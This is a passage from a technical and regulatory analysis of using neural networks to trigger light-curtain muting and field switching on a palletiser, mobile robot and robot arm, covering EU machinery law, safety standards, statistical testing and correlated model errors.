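The wording favours the narrower reading. If every trained model were self-evolving, the phrase "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough. Under the essential safety requirements in Annex III of the regulation, as quoted by IBF Solutions, the risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable as "an intended evolution" of the machine's self-evolving behaviour during its lifecycle. A frozen network does not evolve in this way after the sale.

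Under the narrower reading, however, items 5 and 6 would cover almost nothing. Makers have good reason to freeze their models, because a test result might soon stop applying to a safety function that kept changing after the test. The compulsory assessment would therefore miss nearly all learned safety functions, including those with no harmonised standards and uncertain risk assessments. A court could reasonably adopt either reading.

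How much the answer matters depends on the product:

| Product | Broader reading | Narrower reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network built into the palletiser by its maker | notified body compulsory (Part A, item 6) | maker can declare conformity alone |
| Frozen person detector sold separately | notified body compulsory (Part A, item 5) | notified body unless harmonised standards cover everything (Part B) |
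| Network that keeps learning in service | notified body compulsory | notified body compulsory |

A separately sold person detector would probably need a notified body in any case, because the standards for it are missing. The Commission's request for new machinery standards, adopted in January 2025, covers AI-powered safety features. But that April, the representative of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC said he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). He suggested this might be because few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems.

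In April 2026 the Commission was reviewing about 670 existing standards. It planned to list them again under the new regulation, with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements such as those for AI. A maker could then use ISO 13849-1 for the palletiser's contactors but might need other evidence for the network. Makers who have a type-examination certificate under the old directive can keep it until it expires and obtain a supplementary certificate that covers only the AI requirements.

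### The guidance so far

The Commission has promised a guide to the regulation, and a subgroup of experts is drafting the chapter on AI-powered safety functions. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Machinery Experts Group Meeting 07 November 2025* (2025) reports that the subgroup had 41 members and planned three draft texts by 12 January 2026. By April, a "wide variety of positions" had led the subgroup's leader to write a base proposal for everyone to comment on, according to the Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026).

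IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the editorial group had still not fully approved the draft in October. On 5 November 2026, the Commission's expert group approved four other chapters, on seats and restraints, vibrations, overhead power lines, and protection against corruption of software and data. The palletiser's maker therefore still has no official answer about frozen models, less than two months before the regulation applies.

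Even a finished chapter would not settle the matter, because the Commission has told the expert group that the guide is not binding and that binding interpretation is up to the Court of Justice. The notified bodies may have more influence at first, since they assess the products. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (May 2026), a list from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, already includes a sheet on items 5 and 6.

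### What the AI omnibus changed in July 2026

Annex I of the AI Act divides the EU's product laws into two sections. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products covered by a law in Section A. For products covered by a law in Section B, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the requirements have to come through the product law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It came into force on 27 July 2026.

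The omnibus requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These are detailed rules that the Commission adopts itself, and they take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within two months. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, as well as its rules on quality management, monitoring after the sale and reporting of serious incidents.

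For the palletiser's maker, the data-quality requirement might mean collecting images of torn film, half-empty pallets and people walking close beside a load. The monitoring requirement might mean finding out from customers how often the network had muted the curtain for something other than a load.

The AI Act still determines which AI systems are high-risk. The system must be a safety component or itself a product, and product law must require third-party assessment of the product. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, products in Part B of the machinery list also meet this second condition, even if the maker avoids a notified body by applying harmonised standards. A frozen network inside an ordinary palletiser would meet the condition only on the broader reading of "self-evolving". On the narrower reading, the maker would not need a notified body or have to meet the new requirements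 of 2028.

Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, makers may use the standards written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that complies with them is presumed to conform to the AI requirements in Annex III. The palletiser's maker can therefore design to those standards, but still needs a notified body under Part A.

### The legislator's reasons and the unions' objection

The omnibus gives overlap between the two laws as the main reason for moving machinery, and calls for a simpler, sectoral approach because of the industry's "specific nature". According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a manufacturer should no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component under the AI Act and for the complete machine. EUROGIP stresses that the legislator intended to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, though the effect will depend on the delegated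 acts.

The European Trade Union Confederation objects to moving machinery out of Section A. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the move leaves such systems without AI-specific rules until 2028, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer the safeguards. They accept that the AI Act's standards offer some continuity, but say that standards cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. They also argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work. The omnibus itself names three provisions of the Act that let manufacturers combine AI assessments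 with their existing procedures.

The two-year gap is a weaker argument against the move than it looks, because machinery would have had to wait until August 2028 even if it had stayed in Section A. The AI Act's high-risk obligations had not yet begun to apply to machinery, and the omnibus postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028 for Section A products. But in Section A, the requirements would then have applied automatically. Now they depend on the Commission finishing the delegated acts on time and including every requirement, so the unions have good reason to ask for a timetable.

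The Machinery Regulation also requires makers of machinery with self-evolving behaviour to ensure that the machinery logs safety-relevant decisions and that people can still intervene, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide. These logs could provide the record missing from the forklift example. But if "self-evolving" excludes frozen models, the maker of a forklift with a frozen network might not have to provide them.

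### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440

The law determines who must assess a learned trigger, but the assessor also needs technical criteria. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI systems, sorts AI into levels by its role in relation to a safety function. The table gives examples of these levels for the palletiser.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
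| A1 | works in the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | network decides when to mute the curtain |
| A2 | works in the safety system but cannot make its decisions | network reports a dirty lens to maintenance staff |
| B1 | helps to develop the safety system and can make decisions about the developed function | tool writes the muting program |
| B2 | helps to develop the safety system but cannot make such decisions | tool suggests test cases for an engineer to choose from |
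| C | works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | planning software sends people past the curtain more often |
| D | works outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no effect | network counts pallets for stock records |

A muting network belongs in level A1 rather than B1, even when frozen, because the trained model itself runs in the machine.

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. In Class I, engineers can develop and check the AI with existing functional-safety standards. A small decision tree that compares a load's length and height with fixed limits might qualify, since an engineer can read every branch. In Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and find other methods to achieve them, such as extra testing or a conventional monitor that limits the AI's decisions.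 In Class III, no such methods are available. A deep network that recognises loads from camera images is at best Class II, and its maker would have to argue that the extra methods are sufficient.

This technical report gives the maker and the assessor a common way to describe the problem, but not a way to certify the trigger. Technical reports contain guidance and no requirements, so a product can't conform to one. This report also sets no limit on how many people the trigger may fail to detect at PL d.

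ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. Its three parts, which cover requirements, guidance and examples of application, were still in draft in 2025. Once published, it could give assessors requirements for a network at level A1. It would not by itself create a presumption of conformity in the EU, because it would not be a harmonised standard, but a notified body could still use it as evidence of good practice.

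### The 2026 draft of IEC 62998-1

IEC 62998-1 applies only to sensors that protect people and that existing product standards do not fully cover, according to the scope of the 2019 edition as reproduced by BSI, the British standards body. The scope explicitly includes distinguishing people from other objects. The standard uses performance classes, which correspond to PL and SIL, rather than the ESPE types in IEC 61496.

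The 2019 edition is only a technical specification. CLC/IEC TC 44's draft *prEN IEC 62998-1:2026* (2026) would replace it with a full international standard. Voting closed on 1 May 2026, and publication is planned for September 2027. The changes include requirements on security vulnerabilities and a mandatory annex on models, including those engineers use to simulate tests.

The draft covers failures that a PFH leaves out. It limits how often environmental interference may cause a sensor to lose its ability to detect and has a table of minimum probabilities for correct decisions. A sensor can also output confidence information with its decision, which a controller could use to keep the curtain active when the camera's view is poor. The draft also limits the performance class that can be claimed for two sensors used together.

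To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one person in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a miss. The 60 trials in the German test for mobile machinery, even without a miss, would show only that the miss rate is below about one in 20. Simulation could supply more trials, but a network may respond differently to simulated images than to real ones, so the maker would first have to show that both give similar results.

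Of the three documents, this draft comes closest to offering a way to certify a learned trigger, because an assessor can test how well a sensor detects people without knowing how its software reaches a decision. But it has no separate clause on machine learning, so it has no dedicated rules for selecting training data or approving a retrained model. A related specification, IEC TS 62998-3, covers sensor technologies and algorithms. The draft also suits a camera that checks the opening for people better than one that only recognises pallets. The palletiser's maker would have to show that the network can distinguish a load alone from a load with a person beside it.

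### Muting rules in the United States

US law places most of the responsibility for machine guarding on the employer who uses the machine. OSHA's general guarding rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires employers to guard the point of operation but does not set out conditions for muting. The rule for mechanical power presses, 1910.217, permits muting of a presence-sensing device during the upstroke, when the press slide is moving away from the die, for feeding, ejecting parts and checking circuits. The slide's position triggers the muting, so the control system does not have to recognise a person or a load.

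Most of the US detail is in voluntary standards. ANSI B11.19 includes muting in its requirements for safeguards, and ANSI/A3 R15.06 is the US version of ISO 10218 for robots. OSHA can cite these standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard, even where it has no specific rule. OSHA has no equivalent of the EU's category for self-evolving safety components. A US buyer of the palletiser might still ask for a private certificate, like the one UL issued for the SR-1, but OSHA's guarding rules would not require an outside assessment just because a trained model triggers the muting.

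OSHA has, however, required outside assessment for another use of light curtains. Since 1988, its press rule has allowed a curtain to start the press as soon as the operator's hands are clear, if an organisation recognised by OSHA validates the system. When OSHA reviewed the rule in 2004, no organisation had taken on this role, so employers could not lawfully use the method. The EU could have a similar problem if too few notified bodies can assess learned safety functions. At the April 2025 meeting, Ireland asked whether machines with AI would need two different notified bodies, and the Commission could not yet give a definitive answer.

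## Putting a learned model in place of each trigger

Suppose the palletiser's maker removes the four muting sensors and mounts a camera above the opening. A neural network classifies each image, and whenever the output is "pallet, no person", the safety controller mutes the light curtain. The network does not change after training. It is still unclear whether such a network needs assessment by a notified body in the EU, but either way the maker would have to show that it can replace the muting sensors.

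### The camera and the muting conditions

The table lists the main conditions for muting. "With added hardware" means that the camera could meet the condition only with another device.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least two independent signals start muting | with added hardware | one camera and one network supply a single signal |
| The signals have the right order and timing | with added hardware | the network can track the load, but another device must check that the images are current |
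| Nobody can get in beside the load | with added hardware | a narrow gap or swing doors must keep people out, as with beams |
| Muting ends when the load has passed or a signal drops out | yes | the curtain and the safety controller can do this |
| A time limit ends muting | yes | the timer is in the safety controller |
| Muting cannot start once the curtain has stopped the machine | yes | the safety controller can block it |
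| The sensors detect the material and not just the pallet | yes | the maker can train the network on loaded and empty pallets |
| Normal operation reveals sensor faults | no | passing pallets do not test whether the network recognises people |
| A person cannot produce the muting signals | no | nobody can list every image that the network would classify as a pallet |
| The trigger reaches the PL of the stop it suspends | no | there is no agreed way to derive a PL from a network's error rate |

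Most of the conditions the camera meets concern what happens after the decision to mute, so they don't depend on how the trigger works. The camera may handle mesh containers better than beams do.

Two outputs from the network, "pallet" and "no person", would not be independent signals, because both come from the same image. If steam hid a worker, both could be wrong at once. A pair of beams could provide the second signal. The maker also needs a check for frozen images. If the camera kept sending a picture of a departing pallet, the output would remain "pallet, no person" until the time limit expired.

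The condition on revealing faults is harder to meet. Every passing load tests the beams fully. The network has to accept loads and reject people, but a line that sends out a pallet every two minutes tests only acceptance, 720 times a day. If the network lost its ability to reject people, the line would keep running without a fault message. IEC's contents list for the 2026 edition of IEC 62046 includes a clause on functional testing to find undetected faults. Someone can test a beam by blocking it, but having a test person walk up to the opening shows only that the network recognises that person in those clothes and that pose.

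When beams trigger muting, the builder can work out what a person would have to do to start it, as with the trolley in the earlier example. If a network replaces the beams, a worker might pass as a pallet by carrying a large box or crouching behind wrapped goods, and the builder could discover this only by testing. IEC 62046 covers cameras, but the product standards it refers to are for reference-pattern and stereo-vision techniques, not learned recognition.

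### How often the network may be wrong

Suppose one person an hour approaches the opening, and the network mistakes one person in 1,000 for a pallet. The controller then wrongly mutes the curtain

1 per hour × 10⁻³ = 10⁻³ times per hour

or almost nine times a year if the line runs day and night. The upper limit for PL d is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is 1,000 times lower.

This comparison is only illustrative, because PFH covers faults in the control system, whereas a recognition error can happen when every part is working. Many wrong mutings would also hurt nobody, because the person turns back or the machine is standing still. But even if only one in 100 put someone in danger, the rate would still be ten times the PL d limit.

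To get down to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the network could make only one error in a million approaches. A network with exactly this error rate would get through n independent trials without an error with a probability of (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, this probability must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3,000,000

At one approach an hour, a single line would need about 342 years to collect 3 million trials, and 1,000 lines would need 125 days. A single error would raise the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million. During the trials, the beams would have to control muting while the network's output was only recorded, and someone would need another way to know when a person was present.

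Independent trials are also harder to collect than images. At 30 frames per second, a person who stands at the opening for ten seconds appears in 300 images but provides roughly one trial. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) wanted to show that wrong detections by learned car detectors that use laser scanners stayed below a given limit. When they counted each continuous recording as one unit, neither of two well-known public driving datasets was large enough for any limit they considered. In a factory, independent trials are also limited because the same few dozen employees walk past every day.

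*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives the requirements for a sign detector from a failure target for the whole system, and also assumes that trials are independent. That assumption makes the calculation possible, but the maker still has to justify it. High accuracy on a standard test may not be enough to meet the required failure limit. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images, which is unusable if the limit is once in 10⁹.

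### Why a second network adds less than it seems to

The maker could add a second network and mute the curtain only when both outputs are "pallet, no person". If each network made an error in one approach in 1,000, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in a million approaches. But suppose 5% of each network's errors are shared, meaning that the same person deceives both. The probability that both are wrong is then

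0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

This is 20 times better than one network but 50 times worse than the result calculated by assuming independent errors. Shared errors account for nearly all of the remaining risk, just as common causes accounted for most of it with the muting sensors. The common-cause checklist in ISO 13849-1 was not written for networks trained on the same images.

Software engineers met the same problem long before neural networks became common. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system chooses an output by vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 versions each failed at least once, and failed together significantly more often than independent programs would. Programmers with similar training and reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same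 way.

Different networks also seem to make similar mistakes. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), a study from the reinsurer Munich RE and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, found substantial combined risks, particularly when models shared algorithms, training data or an underlying foundation model. Many person detectors start from the same public datasets. Buying better models may not make shared mistakes less likely, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models made more similar mistakes.

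Poor input could increase the overlap in failures. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) compared the failures of 14 models that process several kinds of input. For each pair, the overlap was the number of examples that both models failed, divided by the number that at least one failed. The average rose from 0.17 with clean inputs to 0.49 with the strongest corruption. For two models that fail equally often, 0.49 means that they share about two-thirds of their failures. Chance explains part of the rise, because models that fail more often will also fail on more of the same examples. These were not person detectors, so the results can't show whether 5% is right for the palletiser. But glare or steam at the opening would affect both networks at once.

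Running the same network twice helps even less. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, follow paths in pictures several times. When two runs of a model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong answer in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

Kurzidem and colleagues recommend combining several models, so that one detects people whom another misses, and combining different types of sensor. Combining sensor types is more promising for the palletiser, because a worker whose clothing makes two camera networks miss them still blocks a beam and reflects a laser.

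### New surroundings and retrained networks

A beam works the same way whether the goods are in brown cardboard or blue film, but a network's measured error rate applies only to conditions like those in the test. The rate might change when the factory introduces new uniforms, replaces the lamps or leaves a door open to the winter sun, even though no component has failed.

Patel and Jung tested how well an uncertainty threshold carries over to new conditions. Their detectors rejected any detection whose uncertainty was above the threshold. They chose a threshold that kept wrong detections within a limit under one condition, then kept it under another. When they counted individual frames, wrong detections exceeded the limit after changes from near to far objects and from clear weather to rain. A common measure of how well the uncertainty scores separate right from wrong detections did not get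 worse in rain, so an engineer who monitored only that measure would have missed the problem. Where a threshold did keep wrong detections within the limit after a change, it rejected most of the correct detections.

These wrong detections showed cars that did not exist or put cars in the wrong place. The equivalent error at the palletiser is to output "pallet" when there is no pallet, which is the dangerous error for muting.

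Training images can also teach the network a false clue. Kurzidem and colleagues warn against collecting all the good examples by day and all the bad ones at night. If the maker photographed people at the opening only in one weekend session, with half the lights off, the network might learn to associate dim light with people. Test images from the same session would not reveal the mistake, but the clue would be missing on Monday, when the lights were fully on.

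The maker can retrain the network with new images, but the 3 million trials tested the old version. Learning to recognise a new uniform may make the network worse at recognising an old one. If the trials take 125 days on 1,000 lines, a maker who retrained every three months would replace each version before finishing its test. Running the new version on stored recordings would be much faster, but the test is valid only if the cameras and surroundings are still the same and nobody has used the recordings for training. If the maker keeps adjusting the network until it passes, the recordings in effect become training data.

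### Errors that self-tests do not reveal

Checks for a dirty lens or a lost connection do not reveal that a network has misclassified a sharp image. One option is to mute only when the network's confidence score is high. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested how far such scores can be trusted. They had three vision-language models classify situations in camera images from mobile robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Two models tended to be modestly more confident when they were correct. The third, InternVL, tended to be more confident when it was wrong if it had only camera images. For the longest image sequences, the correlation between its confidence and correctness was about −0.5, so a high threshold would have favored wrong answers.

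Agreement between models doesn't make a confident answer safe either. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples of three separately trained vision-language models making the same mistake with high confidence, without using the relevant part of the image.

Another option is a monitor that detects unfamiliar input. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, added one to a system that predicts how a person next to a robot arm will move. The monitor was almost perfect at separating the usual images of people from images of tigers. But it removed only two of the system's 436 failed predictions in the main test, because the other 434 came from input that looked ordinary enough to pass.

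A network may encode the relevant facts without using them in its answer. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) edited photographs of building sites to make 355 pairs, each showing the same worker once near an excavator and once far away. Zhou asked two vision-language models whether the excavator could strike the worker. The models' internal activations let Zhou tell the near scenes from the far ones fairly reliably. Yet Qwen2.5-VL classified 74% of the far scenes as hazardous, and InternVL3.5 classified all of them that way. The presence of a worker affected the hazard score 2.4 times as much as distance did in Qwen and 3.2 times as much in InternVL.

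These models had apparently learned that a worker and an excavator together mean danger, so they at least err on the side of caution. A muting network could learn the opposite, that a wrapped load on the conveyor means nobody is there, because almost every ordinary picture of such a load has no person in it.

### An "empty aisle" signal for a mobile robot

The mobile robot that collects the pallets has a similar problem. At 2 m/s, it needs a protective field 2.85 m long, and it may stop unnecessarily when that field reaches the rack at the end of an aisle. Suppose a camera network on the robot outputs "empty aisle", and the scanner then switches to the 1.05 m field although the robot has not slowed down.

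This violates the main condition for field switching, because an empty aisle does not shorten the robot's stopping distance. A scanner that compares the selected field with the measured speed would stop the robot, so the builder would have to turn off that check. The signal would also need a second, independent source. If the model's output is wrong, the robot can hit someone at about 1.9 m/s, as in the earlier calculation.

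Suppose the robot enters 60 aisles an hour, one in ten has a person in it, and the network misses one person in 1,000. The scanner then uses a field that is too short, with someone in the aisle,

60 × 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 6 × 10⁻³ times per hour

For a fleet of 50 robots running day and night, that is about seven times a day. Most of these people would be out of the robot's way, but the rate is far too high to rely on luck.

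General-purpose models would probably do much worse than one in 1,000. The best model in Farooq and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-VL, classified 73% of the 34,912 frames correctly. Since 72% of the frames were safe, always answering "safe" would have done almost as well. No model recognised more than about 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames (1.06%) as unsafe.

This figure somewhat exaggerates the danger, because a robot could still slow down if the model classified an unsafe frame as potentially unsafe. The models also had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, had no training for the task, and were not given the exact distances that separated the categories. Adding data from the robot's own sensors to the longest image sequences raised Qwen's recognition of potentially unsafe frames from 31% to 50%, but its recognition of unsafe frames stayed close to zero. A dedicated person detector should perform better,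 but its maker would have to prove this in the aisles where the robot works.

The network would be more useful if it could only lengthen the field. The controller would use whichever is longer, the field for the measured speed or the field the network requests. With the robot moving at 1 m/s, a network that recognised someone walking towards the robot could request the 2.9 m field from the earlier calculation instead of the usual 0.8 m. If the network missed the person, the robot would still have the 0.8 m field it has today.

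### A "no one near" signal for a robot arm

Suppose an arm moves at 250 mm/s while people may be close, and a network's output "no one near" raises the limit to 1.5 m/s. In the earlier example, this speed required a separation distance of 1.88 m. The network would have to detect anyone within that distance, including people behind boxes, and withdraw the signal in time for the arm to slow down. "Near" therefore has to mean within a measured distance that allows for the system's delay. If one person an hour comes close and the network misses one in 1,000, the arm runs at 1.5 m/s near someone 10⁻³ times per hour.

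Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested larger models on a similar judgement. The models had to classify simulated clips of a robot and a person indoors as safe, a collision with the surroundings or a collision with the person. A separate task was to predict collisions up to about a second ahead. The researchers scored GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 using an equally weighted average over the three categories. The best score on either task was 56%, while a human expert with the same camera views reached about 75% on both. On average, the models correctly classified 39% of the clips that showed a collision with a person.

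In real recordings of a robot among walking people, GPT-5.5 was right 52% of the time, about chance, when it had to tell safe situations from near-collisions. Its answers almost always followed from its own distance estimates, but those estimates had little to do with the measured distances. In Zhou's experiment, by contrast, the models had information about distance but gave it too little weight, so better distance perception alone would not fix both problems. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and may do better. Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google trained for robotics, raised fewer false alarms than the other two but did not score higher overall. Fewer false alarms would help production but would not make it safer to raise the arm's speed.

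Thumm and colleagues take a more promising approach. Their system does not output "no one near". It estimates a person's pose from camera images and predicts a region for each joint that should contain it over the next fraction of a second. The arm continues only if its planned movement, including a complete stop, stays clear of the whole body. The researchers then convert the prediction errors into a rate per hour:

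PFH = N × P(F) × P(D | F)

N is the number of safety checks per hour, P(F) is the probability that a joint leaves its predicted region, and P(D | F) is the probability that such an error leads to a dangerous contact. With a check every 4 ms, N is 900,000. P(F) was about 1.3% after correcting for successive predictions that show almost the same movement. To estimate P(D | F), the researchers placed the failed predictions at random around a simulated robot 265 billion times and found four dangerous contacts. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, they obtained a PFH of at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, just inside the band for PL d.

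This is a much better argument than an accuracy figure, because it connects the network's errors to actual contacts. But the result depends heavily on the simulated workplace, where a person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk grew in proportion to that time, someone in its path for the whole hour would face a PFH of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is only PL a. The test movements also came from a single person in a public dataset, and the researchers removed movements faster than 2 m/s.

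Thumm and colleagues call their PFH necessary but not sufficient for PL d. The system has only one channel, so it cannot reach Category 3 on its own, and it assumes exactly one person is present. Its calculations took a median of 66 ms on a fast graphics card, during which an arm moving at 1.5 m/s travels about 10 cm. A safety function needs a guaranteed maximum calculation time, which the researchers leave to future work.

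### What a camera could detect that beams cannot

The best argument for a learned trigger is that muting beams, even when working properly, cannot recognise a person riding on a pallet or walking close behind it. A camera above the opening might recognise the rider's head and shoulders, even behind a tall box that would hide them from an upright light curtain.

Suppose the palletiser's opening also takes pallets in, so the maker can't exclude riders by checking the direction of travel. In this example, with invented rates, one person an hour walks up to the opening and one person a month rides in on a pallet. The beams mute the curtain for every rider but for no walker. The network mistakes one walker in 1,000 for a pallet, and it misses one rider in 20 because the load hides part of the body. The line carries 30 pallets an hour, and the network wrongly rejects one in 1,000 of them.

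| What starts muting | Wrong mutings a year, walkers | Wrong mutings a year, riders | Total | Pallets wrongly stopped a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beams alone | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Network alone | 8.8 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 263 |
| Either beams or network | 8.8 | 12 | 20.8 | 0 |
| Both beams and network | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 263 |

The network alone is slightly safer than the beams here, but only because riders are so common. With fewer than about nine riders a year, the beams alone would be safer. Requiring both signals is safest however many riders there are, because the beams reject the walkers and the network rejects most of the riders. Accepting either signal would avoid some false stops, for example by letting mesh containers through, but it would also let through anyone whom either the beams or the network wrongly accepts.

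### A network that can only prevent muting

A builder can combine the beams and the network in two ways. In a veto design, the beams start muting unless the network detects a person. If the camera fails, the line keeps running with ordinary muting, perhaps without anyone noticing. Alternatively, the builder can require both the beams and the network output "pallet, no person" before muting starts, so a failed camera stops the next pallet. This output works like the muting enable signal, and the builder can likewise require it to switch off and on again for every load, which reveals a stuck output.

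In both designs, the beams and the safety controller must still meet all the muting conditions without the network, so the network needs no PL of its own. In the example, even a network that missed half the riders would halve the number of wrong mutings.

This holds only if nobody relaxes another measure because of the camera. If the factory widened the gap beside the load from 23 cm to 50 cm because it expected the network to detect anyone there, safety would depend on the network again. The validation documents should therefore state that the camera does not justify a wider gap, a longer time limit or fewer beams.

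False stops are the main drawback. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson treat wrongly refused access as a usability problem, not a safety problem, because their thesis is about a gate. With muting, poor usability also affects safety. In Zhou's experiment, Qwen still classified 11% of the scenes as hazardous after the worker had been removed from the picture. At that rate, a network would stop 79 of the palletiser's 720 pallets a day. Staff would have to clear many of them with the override, and somebody would soon disconnect the camera. A rate of one false stop per 1,000 pallets would mean about five a week.

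If the veto comes when the load is already in the curtain, the machine stops with the opening blocked, and someone has to use the override. The network should therefore check the load as it approaches. On the example conveyor, a load takes 2.25 s to get from the first muting sensor to the curtain, enough time for about 67 images at 30 frames per second. If a veto came during that time, the controller could stop the conveyor before the load reaches the opening. The controller should also accept a later veto, in case someone steps in behind the load.

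Fraunhofer IKS tested a more general version of this idea for the technology company Hitachi. Its *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that had learned by trial and error to move a workpiece while a person entered its workspace. The researchers surrounded the learned controller with protective and monitoring functions, which they call an AI safety envelope. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each function made the arm safer, and using all of them together worked best. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the arm would have completed safely on its own, but the researchers considered the lost productivity acceptable.

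Such an envelope is easiest to build when a simple device can check the learned output. Beams can check "pallet" by measuring the length and speed of each passing object. "No person" is much harder to check, because that takes another sensor able to detect people around the load. The upright laser scanner described earlier, with a load-shaped gap in its field, could do this. The network would then select from a few predefined gaps, one for each type of pallet. If the selected gap was too small, the load would stop the machine. If the gap was for a pallet 120 cm wide and the load was only 80 cm wide, up to 40 cm beside the load would be unprotected, but the scanner would still cover the rest of the opening. The builder could limit the error further by adding a simple width sensor and accepting the network's selection only when it matches the measured width.
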